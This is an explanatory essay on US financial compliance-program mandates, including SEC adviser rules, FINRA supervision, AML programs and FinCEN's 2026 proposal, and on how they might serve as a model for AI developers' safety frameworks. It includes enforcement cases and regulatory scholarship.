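# Financial compliance-program rules as a model for AI developers' safety obligations

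## What a compliance-program mandate requires, and why it is proposed for AI

A compliance-program mandate is a legal duty to write, carry out and review internal policies meant to prevent violations of the law. The legislature or regulator sets the duty and specifies a few parts of the program, such as a yearly review or a named officer in charge, but leaves most of the content to the firm. In the United States, securities brokers, investment advisers, mutual funds, banks and casinos operate under such mandates. Recent laws place a similar duty on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which must write, publish and follow their own policies for limiting severe risks from their models.

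The financial mandates are decades older than their AI counterparts. In that time, regulators have had to decide what counts as an adequate program, some firms have written good programs and then ignored them, and researchers have tried to find out whether conduct changed. How much of this experience applies to AI depends on how similar the two duties are, so this section begins with what the financial rules require and why they were written this way.

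### One abuse, three kinds of rule

In an old abuse at investment advisers, which are firms that manage other people's money, an employee learns that the firm is about to buy a large block of shares for its clients. He buys some for himself first and sells once the clients' purchase has pushed up the price.

A specific rule against employees trading ahead of clients might forbid them to buy any share in the seven days before the firm buys it for a client. An inspector can enforce that by comparing two dates. But an employee who hears of the plan early and buys eight days ahead has obeyed the rule and done the same harm. A principles-based rule states a goal and leaves the method open. For example, it might require the firm and its staff to put clients' interests ahead of their own, which would also forbid the purchase made eight days ahead. In less clear cases, though, the firm and the regulator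 may read the principle differently, and the firm may not learn which reading applies until it faces a penalty.

A program mandate would instead require the firm to write procedures that keep employees from trading ahead of clients, put someone in charge of them, and check every year whether they work. A large firm could comply by making employees seek approval before every personal trade, and a three-person firm could comply by having the owner read everyone's brokerage statements. Because the regulator now looks at the procedures as well as the trades, a firm with no procedures has broken the mandate even if nobody ever traded ahead of a client. If a firm had sensible procedures and a determined employee evaded them, the firm may not have committed a breach.

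The legal phrase for this is "reasonably designed", which means the program must be designed to suit the firm's risks but need not stop every violation. Regulators judge design separately from implementation, because a firm may have a well-written manual that has no effect on what it does, which lawyers call a "paper program".

### Procedures as a defense, then as a duty

Under one provision of US securities law, a firm can use its compliance program as a defense but is not required to have one. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, penalize a broker that "failed reasonably to supervise" a staff member who broke the law. The SEC may censure the broker, restrict its business, suspend it for up to twelve months or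 revoke its registration. A supervisor has a defense if there were procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable", and if the supervisor carried out their own duties under those procedures without reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them. The defense therefore depends on both the design of the procedures and their implementation. However, a broker with no procedures cannot be penalized under this provision until someone it supervises breaks the law.

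Congress closed that gap for one kind of misconduct, insider trading, after a run of cases involving some of the best-known firms on Wall Street. The *Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988* requires every registered broker to write, maintain and enforce procedures against the misuse of inside information, meaning facts that would matter to investors and that the public does not yet have. The procedures must be "reasonably designed" to prevent that misuse, taking into account the nature of the broker's business. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act imposes the same requirement on investment advisers, in the same words.

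The 1988 duty always applies, but a firm faces the heavy penalty for inadequate procedures only if the SEC shows that the firm knowingly or recklessly failed to establish, maintain or enforce them, and that the failure substantially contributed to or permitted an employee's violation. The penalty can reach the greater of $1 million and three times the profit the employee made or the loss he avoided. Congress also told the SEC to require specific policies wherever it found them necessary, so firms' discretion over their procedures was provisional from the start.

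The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, removes much of that discretion in its own rule. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110) opens with the familiar standard that each firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and it gives the firm final responsibility for supervision. The rule then sets detailed requirements. The firm must assign every registered employee to a named supervisor and meet with each of them at least once a year on compliance matters. A qualified supervisor must review all transactions in the firm's securities business and document the review in writing. Supervisors may not oversee their own activities, report to the people they supervise, or have their pay set by them; a firm too small to manage this must document why. The firm must review its businesses every year. It must also inspect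 each supervisory office annually and other branches at least every three years, using inspectors who neither work at that office nor report to anyone there. A firm can still decide, within limits, how to supervise, but it has little say over whether to perform these tasks.

The anti-money-laundering (AML) program is leaner and covers far more kinds of business. It rests on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. As FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, recounts in a proposal to revise the program rules, Congress gave the Treasury Secretary authority to set minimum standards for AML programs in 1992, and made the programs mandatory in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The statute names four parts:

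- internal policies, procedures and controls;
- a compliance officer;
- an ongoing training program for employees;
- an independent audit function to test the program.

A bank may have its own staff do the testing or hire an outside party. FinCEN later added duties to investigate customers, which some call the fifth pillar. The rules now cover eleven types of institution, including casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals. FINRA's rule concerns a broker's own staff, but an AML program must also guard against what customers do with the firm's services. An AI developer worried about misuse of its models has a similar problem.

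### The adviser rule of 2003

The mandate closest to a general duty of self-regulation is SEC Rule 206(4)-7, which applies to investment advisers. The SEC adopted it in December 2003 in the release *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*. Under the rule, a registered adviser may not lawfully give investment advice unless it does three things. It must adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent the firm and the people it supervises from violating the Advisers Act. It must review, at least annually, whether those policies are adequate and how effectively it has implemented them. And it must designate a chief compliance officer to administer them. An inadequate program is itself a violation, because the SEC wanted to be able to act on a weak program before it had "a chance to harm clients or investors".

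The SEC proposed the rule on February 5, 2003, because it had too few examiners. The mutual fund scandals of that year had not yet come to light, though the SEC later presented the rule as part of its response to them. According to the proposing release, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers* (2003), about 7,790 advisers and 5,030 funds were registered with the SEC, and together they controlled more than $21 trillion. In fiscal year 2002, SEC staff examined 1,570 advisers and 278 fund groups. With those resources, the SEC could give each adviser a routine examination only once every five years. Examiners had already begun testing firms' internal controls instead of individual transactions, but no rule required advisers to have comprehensive controls. The SEC also wrote that, in its experience, firms with effective programs were much less likely to violate the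 law, though it gave no figures for this.

In the months before adoption, federal and state authorities found fund managers and brokers engaging in late trading and market timing, or helping favored customers to do so. Both practices exploit the way a mutual fund sets one price a day for its shares. In late trading, a customer places an order after the fund has set the day's price but still receives that price, and so can trade on news that has arrived since. Market timing is rapid in-and-out trading that takes advantage of stale prices, for instance when a fund values its Asian shares at closing prices from markets that shut many hours earlier. The gains come at the expense of the fund's long-term investors. One of the first cases the SEC settled, in November 2003, was against Putnam Investment Management for failing to disclose potential self-dealing.

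The SEC wrote that the misconduct "confirms the need for these rules". All three duties on advisers were already in the February proposal. The scandals had a more visible effect on the companion rule for funds, Rule 38a-1. The SEC had seen executives overrule their own compliance staff to keep valued customers who were market timing. In the final version, a fund's chief compliance officer reports directly to the fund's board, and only the board can remove that officer. The SEC also added a ban on coercing or misleading the officer. Fund management companies had asked to keep their existing arrangements, with several compliance managers at different service providers, but the SEC refused because it believed those arrangements had contributed to the lapses.

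The SEC declined to tell advisers what their policies had to contain, mainly because advisers vary so much. A one-person financial planner and a global firm with a brokerage arm face different conflicts of interest, and a list of required elements that suited one would not suit the other. Some commenters asked for a template, but the SEC answered that any template would be voluminous and that firms would have to rewrite most of it anyway. It instead told each adviser to identify the conflicts and other risks in its own operations and then design policies to address them. The SEC also listed ten topics that it expected policies to cover where relevant, from the allocation of trades among clients to business continuity plans, but it put the list in the release and not in the rule. It estimated that an adviser would spend an average of 80 hours a year documenting all this, which is modest for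 a duty that covers every part of the business.

The SEC had also asked in February whether outside experts should review advisers' and funds' compliance. In December it set the idea aside but called it a "viable" option if the new measures proved too weak. An adviser therefore reviews its own program under Rule 206(4)-7, while a bank must have someone independent test its program under the AML rules.

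### A mandate for fast machines

Seven years later the SEC wrote a stricter mandate. Exchanges let member brokers send orders directly to their systems, and by 2010 brokers were lending this access to customers, including high-speed trading firms. Some brokers did not check the orders sent under their names, or relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of what could go wrong. An algorithm can place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a malfunctioning algorithm sent repeated orders at that rate, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, the market would receive 120,000 unintended orders worth $720 million.

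Rule 15c3-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), begins like its predecessors by requiring a broker with market access to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of that business. It then requires the controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The controls must also keep unauthorized people off the trading systems and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The broker must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

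The firm still chooses its own limits. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "appropriate" price or size parameters, so a broker that sets its limits far too high can have every required control in place and no protection. But the SEC decided which dangers the program must address, and it requires the check to happen before the order reaches the market. Of all the financial mandates, this one is closest to AI in subject, because it covers automated systems that act faster than their owners can watch, in a business where one firm's error can spread to others.

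### The theory of making firms write their own rules

Scholars of regulation have explained why a government might want such rules and how they are likely to fail. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the boldest version of the idea in a 1982 article, *Enforced Self-Regulation*. Each company would write rules fitted to its own operations, and a government agency would approve them or send them back if they were too lax. An internal compliance group would then enforce the rules, and government inspectors would audit that group. The compliance director would have a legal duty to tell the agency whenever management overruled the group's findings. Breaking the approved rules would be an offense, as if the state had written them. Braithwaite expected this system to produce better-fitting rules and more thorough inspection than government could supply alone. He also recognized that approving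 rules firm by firm would be costly and that companies might draft rules to suit themselves.

Rule 206(4)-7 is weaker than Braithwaite's proposal because no agency approves an adviser's policies before they take effect. The SEC may first read them years later, in an examination or after a violation.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave a more general account in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), using examples from food safety and industrial chemicals. They argued that government can intervene at any of three stages of a firm's activity. It can require a particular technology or action, set a standard for results, or require the firm to plan by studying its own hazards and devising controls for them. Requiring particular actions works when firms are much alike and the regulator knows what works. Setting standards for results works when someone can measure the results. Mandated planning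 is most attractive when firms differ widely and results are hard to measure. Investment advisers fit this description well, since a client may not notice a breach of duty for years. But a firm whose interests diverge from the public's may plan badly on purpose, or plan well and not act, so Coglianese and Lazer treated government oversight as part of the design.

In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a legal scholar who studied British financial regulation, described several ways in which open-ended principles can defeat their own purpose. They are supposed to give firms flexibility, but a nervous firm may become overly cautious or copy its competitors. They need enforcement to be credible, but if the regulator punishes firms for reasonable readings of a vague text, firms will demand detailed rules. They also rely on a degree of trust between regulator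 and firm that they cannot create by themselves. FINRA's Rule 3110, which combines a general standard with inspection schedules, is the kind of text one would expect after some years of pressure for detailed rules.

### The argument for AI

An AI safety framework is a developer's own written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It typically names the dangers the developer considers most serious, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each danger, it describes the level of capability at which the danger becomes real, the tests that would show whether a model has reached that level, and the safeguards the developer will then apply before training the model further or releasing it. It also assigns responsibility for these decisions and provides for revision. Companies first wrote such documents voluntarily, but California law now requires them,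 under the name "frontier AI framework". Like an investment adviser with a compliance manual, the developer identifies its own risks and designs its own controls, and outsiders can then hold it to what it wrote. However, an adviser's procedures are meant to prevent violations of the Advisers Act, so an examiner can compare them with the Act's prohibitions. No comparable body of rules establishes how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, so the developer often has to write the threshold as well as the procedure.

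Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI companies are a better target for regulation than individual models. Their example is California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold, because much of its ability came from newer training methods and from extra computation while answering. Any such technical threshold may quickly become outdated. A company's total spending on AI research or computing power is a more stable basis for deciding whom to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks depend on the company rather than on any model, such as how well it guards its algorithmic secrets or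 watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety-critical systems. They point to financial services and insurance as areas where US law already regulates firms because risky products change fast.

The paper's proposal leaves room for rules about models and uses, and it does not cover narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. The paper also takes no position on which duties a covered company should have, so it supports the financial model's choice to regulate the firm but leaves open whether the firm should write its own rules.

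By one count, five to ten US companies are at the frontier, which weakens the analogy with finance. The SEC turned to program mandates because it had thousands of advisers to watch and no single list of requirements would fit them all. Neither reason applies strongly to ten companies doing broadly similar work. An agency could examine each one every year, and could even approve their frameworks in advance, as Braithwaite wanted, provided it had staff who understood them. The problem of knowledge does carry over to AI, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes that argument.

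Schuett and colleagues place possible requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as an order to test models for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behavior would serve its goal. Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time and think some requirements could already be rules.

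The paper lists seven assumptions on which its proposal depends. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The fourth is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The fifth and sixth are that regulators have limited expertise and information, but that they can judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. The seventh is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer a regime with more rules.

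The argument depends most on the sixth assumption, which is also the least obvious. Judging whether a company's tests would reveal a dangerous capability takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good test, and according to the paper, regulators have too little of it. The assumption is still plausible, because a reviewer who could not design the tests can ask for reasons, compare companies and notice what is missing. SEC examiners did something similar when they tested advisers' controls, but they had settled law to work from and hundreds of firms a year to compare. The fourth assumption is the reason oversight cannot wait. A legislature that adopted the principles but postponed oversight would leave developers to interpret their own duties, with commercial reasons to interpret them loosely.

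## How regulators decide whether a program is adequate

The law requires a program to be "reasonably designed". In US finance, an examiner or enforcement lawyer usually decides whether a firm's program meets that standard, and only occasionally does a judge decide. No statute sets out a method, but securities and banking regulators ask much the same four questions: what risks the firm's business creates, whether its written policy addresses them, whether staff carry out the policy, and whether anyone ignored a warning.

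### The four questions, and where hindsight enters

The risks depend on what the firm does. A lender that puts its employees on company boards will learn things that other investors do not know, and a bank that wires money abroad for new customers faces risks that a small-town savings bank does not. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to revise the AML program rules would have each institution evaluate its products, services, customers, locations and distribution channels (the ways it opens accounts and delivers services). A firm that buys a standard manual and does not adapt it to its own business is likely to fail at this first question.

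The regulator then compares the written policy with those risks. FinCEN gives the example of a bank whose own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk, but which keeps its old procedures and still treats those customers as low-risk. Although the testing worked, the program is no longer reasonably designed because the bank didn't change it in response to the result.

The third question is whether the program works in practice, since a good policy may still go unused. Failures that FinCEN commonly sees include understaffed firms that perform controls late or not at all, and monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions, as TD Bank's did.

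To answer the fourth question, the regulator looks for signs that the firm knew about the problem. A warning may come from an independent test, an examiner's informal comment, a management report showing a growing backlog, or an employee who works on the program. Under the proposal, a bank risks formal action if it does not reasonably address such warnings. AI developers receive similar warnings, such as failed safety tests and complaints from security staff.

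Hindsight mainly biases answers to the first two questions. An investigator often starts from a suspicious trade or a laundered payment and works back to the policy, and by then the missing procedure looks obvious. The legal question is whether a sensible firm would have seen the risk beforehand, which is hard to judge fairly once the harm is known. The fourth question is less vulnerable to hindsight because a dated audit report shows what the firm knew and when. But FinCEN would have examiners ask whether a bank "knows or should know" that a lack of resources could stop its program from working, and "should know" still leaves room for hindsight.

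### Four cases about inside information

Section 204A of the Advisers Act makes an inadequate inside-information policy a violation in itself, so the SEC has been able to penalize several investment advisers for weak policies without alleging that anyone traded illegally.

Ares Management paid $1 million in a 2020 SEC case concerning a public company in which it had invested several hundred million dollars. The investment gave Ares the right to place a senior employee on the company's board. Ares learned from him about possible changes in senior management and decisions about the company's debt and hedging. It then bought more than a million of the company's shares, about 17 percent of those available to the public. Ares's policy required compliance staff to approve such purchases, but the SEC found that the policy did not account for the special position of an employee who sits on a board.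 The SEC also found that compliance staff had not adequately asked him and the deal team what they knew, or recorded their answers.

Sound Point Capital Management managed and traded collateralized loan obligations, which are funds that buy a pool of corporate loans and sell investors slices of it. These slices, called tranches, have different exposure to losses. As a lender, Sound Point sometimes held confidential information about a company whose loans were in a pool. If that company was about to default, a tranche might be worth less than its buyer believed. In 2019, Sound Point sold tranches while it knew confidential facts about one troubled borrower. The SEC found that the firm had lacked written procedures for checking, before it traded a tranche, whether it held inside information about the underlying loans. Sound Point paid $1.8 million in 2024.

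Marathon Asset Management, which paid $1.5 million in 2024, invested in the debt of companies in financial trouble. It sometimes joined ad hoc committees, informal groups of creditors that negotiate with such a company. A committee hires financial advisers, who may receive confidential information from the company while the committee's members are still free to trade. The SEC found that Marathon's general policy on inside information did not deal adequately with this arrangement. In particular, the policy did not require Marathon to look into how the advisers handled that information.

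All three firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's case against Ares is the hardest to dismiss as hindsight, because a board seat is an obvious source of inside information and Ares's own staff could have asked about it before each purchase. Sound Point's gap was harder to see, because the information concerned a single loan and the trade was in a fund that held many loans. Marathon's was harder still, because the information was held by advisers Marathon did not employ, and a policy addressing this would have had to cover outsiders' conduct.

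The SEC's 2023 complaint against Virtu, a large trading firm, raised a simpler problem. Virtu carried out orders for big institutional investors and also traded with its own money. According to the SEC, for about fifteen months ending in April 2019, almost anyone at the firm, including those trading its money, could open a database of the institutions' completed trades with two widely shared generic usernames and passwords. The firm's traders could have used the data to anticipate what a customer would do next. The SEC charged Virtu with failing to maintain adequate procedures and with misleading customers about its safeguards, but it did not need to show that a trader had used the data. The allegation depends very little on hindsight, because sharing a password immediately undermines a barrier between departments. Virtu disputed the charges and, unlike the three advisers, did not settle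 when the SEC brought its case.

### Whether firms had fair notice

Firms object that they learn what "reasonably designed" means from other firms' settlements. A settled order describes one firm's gap and the SEC's view of it. The firm has agreed not to contest the findings, so no judge decides whether its policy was unreasonable. A firm that manages billions of dollars has little reason to spend years in court over a penalty of one or two million, so other firms follow the SEC's interpretation without a court having tested it. US courts do require fair notice before an agency punishes someone. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court asked whether a party acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from its rules and public statements.

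Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, raised a related objection in dissents about public companies' duty to keep internal accounting controls. These controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions happen as management has authorized. In 2023, Charter Communications paid $25 million after the SEC found that it lacked controls to ensure that its share buybacks met its board's conditions. Peirce and Uyeda argued that the majority was using an accounting provision to make companies adopt whatever policies the SEC considered good practice. They repeated the objection in 2024, when the SEC applied the provision to the printing company R.R. Donnelley's response to a cyberattack.

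In July 2024, in a rare court test of that theory, a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that poor cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds was a failure of internal accounting controls. The judge held that the provision covers financial accounting, not every control a company ought to have. The ruling suggests that a long run of settlements can rest on a reading of the law that a court will reject. It helps an adviser such as Marathon less, because Section 204A expressly requires policies on inside information. The adviser can object only that nobody had told it how extensive those policies had to be.

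The SEC's defenders reply that firms have other sources of notice. Section 204A requires each adviser to consider the nature of its business, so a firm that joins creditors' committees should expect to need a policy for them. SEC staff also publish risk alerts about weaknesses they have found in examinations. In an April 2022 alert, they warned advisers about inside information from expert networks, from investors who work at public companies, and from "alternative data" such as satellite images or card payments.

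This reply is strong against Ares and weaker against the other two. The 2022 alert came three years after Sound Point's sale and focused on different sources of information. The duty to tailor a policy requires a firm to look for its own risks, but it does not define how many steps removed from the firm a risk must be before a reasonable policy may leave it out. Repeated examinations of similar firms can reduce that uncertainty. AI developers have no comparable record of examinations and orders, so the first few enforcement cases against them would have to set much of the standard.

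### When a bank regulator must act

The SEC may choose whether to bring a case over a weak program, but bank regulators have less discretion. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(s), the federal banking agencies must require banks to "establish and maintain" procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, and must review those procedures when they examine a bank. If a bank has failed to do so, or has failed to correct a problem with the procedures that the agency previously reported, the agency "shall" order it to cease and desist. The order is legally binding and usually lists the corrections the bank must make. A parallel statute covers credit unions.

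Because the order is mandatory, much depends on how examiners classify what they find. They check each required element of the AML program, and a weakness in one element does not by itself mean that the program has failed. If a few tellers took their annual training late, the bank can fix the problem in a month. But if the system that looks for suspicious payments has never covered the bank's foreign wire transfers, the controls have failed where the risk is greatest, and flawless training will not make up for it. Examiners can then treat the failed element as a violation of the program requirement as a whole, which triggers the mandatory order.

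In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration issued a joint statement on when a deficient compliance program would lead to a mandatory order, replacing guidance from 2007. The agencies would issue an order if a bank had no adequate written program or did not implement the one it had. They would also do so if defects in one or more elements showed that the program was ineffective, for example where weak controls coincided with highly suspicious activity or insider complicity. Isolated or technical deficiencies would generally not lead to an order.

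The statement also narrowed how the agencies would apply the part of the law about uncorrected problems. Before issuing an order, they would ordinarily need to find substantially the same problem that they had earlier told the bank's board or senior management in writing to correct. A bank could avoid an order if it had made enough progress on a repair that takes longer than the interval between examinations, such as replacing a computer system. The statute's wording did not change, but banks had a clearer account of how serious a failure had to be before "shall" required an order.

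### FinCEN's attempts to define an effective program

FinCEN was also working on this problem, by trying to define a good program. In September 2020 it asked for comments on a three-part definition. An effective program would identify and reasonably reduce the institution's risks, ensure that the institution kept the required records and filed the required reports, and provide information "with a high degree of usefulness to government authorities". According to FinCEN, many of the 111 comments supported the general idea, though institutions worried about the cost and about inconsistent expectations among examiners.

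Congress overtook that effort with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. Under the Act, programs are to be risk-based and give more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. FinCEN's next proposal, in July 2024, would have required programs to be "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed". It also would have made a formal risk assessment the basis of the program and required the board of directors to approve and oversee the program.

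The 86 public comments on FinCEN's 2024 proposal show how institutions can come to see a flexible standard as a checklist. Institutions that already assessed their risks in several ways throughout the year feared that they would have to produce one standard document for examiners. Several asked FinCEN to state that an effective program need not be perfect. They also wanted the rule to use the Act's wording on moving resources from low risks to high ones, because they thought FinCEN's looser wording would let examiners punish a bank for moving them. According to FinCEN, no commenter supported the looser wording. FinCEN withdrew the proposal when it published a new one in April 2026.

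### Establishing a program and maintaining it

The 2026 proposal defines an effective program as one that an institution has established and maintained. An institution establishes a program by designing it with all the required elements, including policies based on its own assessment of its risks, and maintains it by implementing that design "in all material respects". FinCEN argues that this distinction will let a bank know whether a regulator is criticizing the program's design or its daily operation, which usually require different remedies.

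This definition is more modest than the one from 2020. An effective program is no longer defined partly by how useful a bank's information is to the government, although FinCEN's Director would consider that usefulness before deciding whether to act against a bank. In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the rule as a move away from paperwork, complaining that Washington had measured success by the volume of paperwork. Under the proposal, regulators would nevertheless judge a program by its design and execution, not by how much money laundering it stops. That is sensible because nobody can count the crimes a bank has missed. AI safety frameworks are similarly hard to judge by results, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a framework works.

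For banks, the distinction would also determine when regulators may act. If a bank has properly established a program, neither FinCEN nor a banking agency using FinCEN's authority could take significant action under the program rule unless the bank's failure to implement the program was significant or systemic. Isolated, technical or immaterial lapses would not be enough. The proposal places no new limit on enforcement against a bank that has not properly established a program. The limit would cover any formal or informal enforcement action by FinCEN and any written supervisory finding that calls for significant remedial work. Examiners could still make informal observations and suggestions. The limit would not apply to criminal cases, and it would protect only banks, although FinCEN asked whether to extend it to other institutions.

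When a bank enters a new country or starts selling a new product, it must reconsider its risks and change its procedures where necessary. If it fails to do so after a significant change, its program may no longer count as established, and the bank then loses the protection. A regulator who wants to act therefore has a reason to call an old, neglected program a failure of design, while the bank has a reason to call it a minor failure of implementation. The two will be hard to distinguish in cases such as a monitoring system that was adequate when the bank bought it but has since fallen behind the bank's growth.

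Under the proposal, examiners also should not substitute their own judgment for the bank's. FinCEN believes that institutions know their customers and risks better than the government does, and it rejects "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about them. An examiner could not object simply because he would have assigned more staff to wire transfers and fewer to small cash deposits. He could ask whether the bank's choice followed from a reasonably designed risk assessment, and whether the bank knew or should have known that a lack of resources was undermining the program. FinCEN would expect similar restraint from the bank's independent testers.

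This would reduce arguments over matters of taste, but the examiner would still have to judge whether the risk assessment was reasonable. FinCEN says that a surface-level review of the government's priorities would not satisfy the rule, and that it does not intend to permit "paper programs". To enforce those warnings, an examiner has to form a view of what a serious review would have found.

The last major change would require banking agencies to consult FinCEN. An agency planning a significant supervisory action under FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice, along with the relevant examination evidence. It could shorten the period to deal with an unsafe practice. The agency would have to consider the views of FinCEN's Director but would not have to follow them. In reviewing an action, the Director could credit a bank for giving law enforcement highly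 useful information or for making effective use of AI to detect crime. FinCEN (2026) notes in a summary of the proposal that federal banking regulators have never had to consult it in this way. Consultation could make decisions more consistent across agencies. It would also let an office that has not examined the bank comment before the examiners' agency acts.

FinCEN cannot repeal 12 U.S.C. 1818(s), which gives the banking agencies their own authority and requires them to issue orders against banks for certain failures. FinCEN expected the agencies to adopt a similar consultation step when they act under that statute. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA issued a matching proposal in April. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026), they intended to spare banks from having to meet two different standards. If "maintain" means to implement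 a program in all material respects, fewer lapses will count as a failure to "establish and maintain" one, and fewer will require an order. The new definition is harder to apply to the statute's other trigger, which requires an agency to act on "any problem" it has previously reported and the bank has not corrected.

### Reactions and the state of the rule

Under FinCEN's proposal, institutions would face no added risk of significant action solely because they had experimented responsibly with new technology. Two supporters in Congress, Representatives French Hill and Warren Davidson, wanted FinCEN to go further. In a letter of June 9, 2026, they urged it to adopt a final rule that fully empowers institutions to use AI throughout their programs, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026).

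Some lawyers doubted that the proposal was as fundamental a change as FinCEN claimed. *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, describes the four required elements as familiar and notes that supervisors have long accepted that an effective program will miss some illicit transactions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) agrees that the proposal partly codifies existing expectations but sees a broader shift toward effectiveness and a larger role for FinCEN. It also warns clients that the rule offers no safe harbor from criminal law. Both are right, because the required elements would add little for a bank with a sound program, but the enforcement limit and the duty to consult would change what regulators can do about a flawed program.

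The strength of that limit depends on how regulators read "significant or systemic". A narrow reading could keep an agency from acting while a problem is still small, although an early order is often less burdensome for everyone than a late one. The SEC took the opposite approach with advisers in 2003, when it made a weak program a violation so that it could act before clients lost money. FinCEN responds that examiners can still give informal warnings, and that banks risk formal action later if they ignore them. This works only if examiners record the warnings and check how the bank responded.

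The rule was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies in April, issued a matching proposal on July 7. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a September notice for an industry event, offered banks advice on preparing before a final rule appeared. On October 26, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' rules as proposed. FinCEN plans to give institutions twelve months to comply once it issues a final rule, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). The new standard is therefore unlikely to apply to bank examinations before late 2027.

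## Annual reviews, compliance officers and independent testing inside the firm

Years can pass between a regulator's visits, and in the meantime the firm has to find the faults in its own program. Advisers must review their programs every year and name a chief compliance officer, and banks must arrange an independent test. Some rules also require the chief executive's signature.

### The loop and the records it leaves

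The internal checks run in a cycle in which the firm assesses its risks, writes a policy, tests it, reports the findings, corrects any problems and revises the policy. Suppose an adviser manages a pension fund's account for a flat fee and a hedge fund for a share of the profits. It earns more when the hedge fund does well, so its managers have a reason to give the hedge fund the best trades. The risk assessment should produce a list of risks that includes this conflict. The policy might require managers to record, before placing an order, how they will divide the shares between the two clients. The firm then has a dated manual and a record for each order.

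In its 2003 release, the SEC recommended that advisers test for patterns over time, for example by comparing the performance of similarly managed accounts to detect favoritism. The tester keeps a worksheet and, if the hedge fund has done suspiciously well, writes a memo to someone who can act on it. The firm might then repay the pension fund and discipline the manager, and a log should show who made the correction and when. The firm then revises the policy, perhaps to require a second employee to check every allocation, and files the new version of the manual with the old one.

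The loop can break at any step. If the firm adds a new kind of client and nobody updates the list of risks, no policy will cover that client. A tester who checks only whether managers filled in the allocation form will miss a manager who fills it in dishonestly. The memo may go to an executive whose bonus depends on the hedge fund. Or the firm may repay the pension fund but leave the policy unchanged, so the same thing happens the next year. A break after the memo creates the most legal risk for the firm, because the memo is a dated warning that the firm ignored.

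Advisers must keep every version of their policies that was in force during the past five years, along with any records documenting the annual review. Rule 206(4)-7 does not require a written risk assessment, a test worksheet or a correction log.

### The annual review and the written record

According to the SEC's 2003 release, an adviser should consider any compliance problems from the past year, any changes in its own business or its affiliates', and any changes in the law when it conducts its annual review of its policies and their implementation. For example, if a brokerage group buys an adviser, the adviser gains a reason to send clients' trades to its new sister company or to put clients into funds that company sells. The adviser should check whether its existing policies deal with those conflicts. The SEC also told advisers to consider extra reviews after significant events.

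For almost twenty years, advisers had to keep any records they made of the annual review but did not have to make any. In August 2023 the SEC amended the rule to require every registered adviser to document the review in writing. The SEC (2023) explained in the adopting release that some advisers kept no such record, which left its examiners with "limited visibility" into what those firms did. A written review would also help an adviser check that it had considered everything, and prospective clients could ask to see it.

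The new duty was light. The SEC prescribed no format and understood that advisers might use anything from a long report to a short memo or a set of notes compiled during the year. In an earlier survey by the National Society of Compliance Professionals (NSCP), 213 of the 214 members who responded said they already documented their reviews. Members of a professional society probably work at the more careful firms, so the practice may be less common elsewhere. Opponents of the amendment feared higher costs and thought it might deter advisers from hiring consultants or outside lawyers.

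SEC staff had also seen firms improperly claim attorney-client privilege over records of their reviews, sometimes because they had hired their compliance consultants through a law firm. The SEC said firms must hand over the required record promptly when examiners ask for it.

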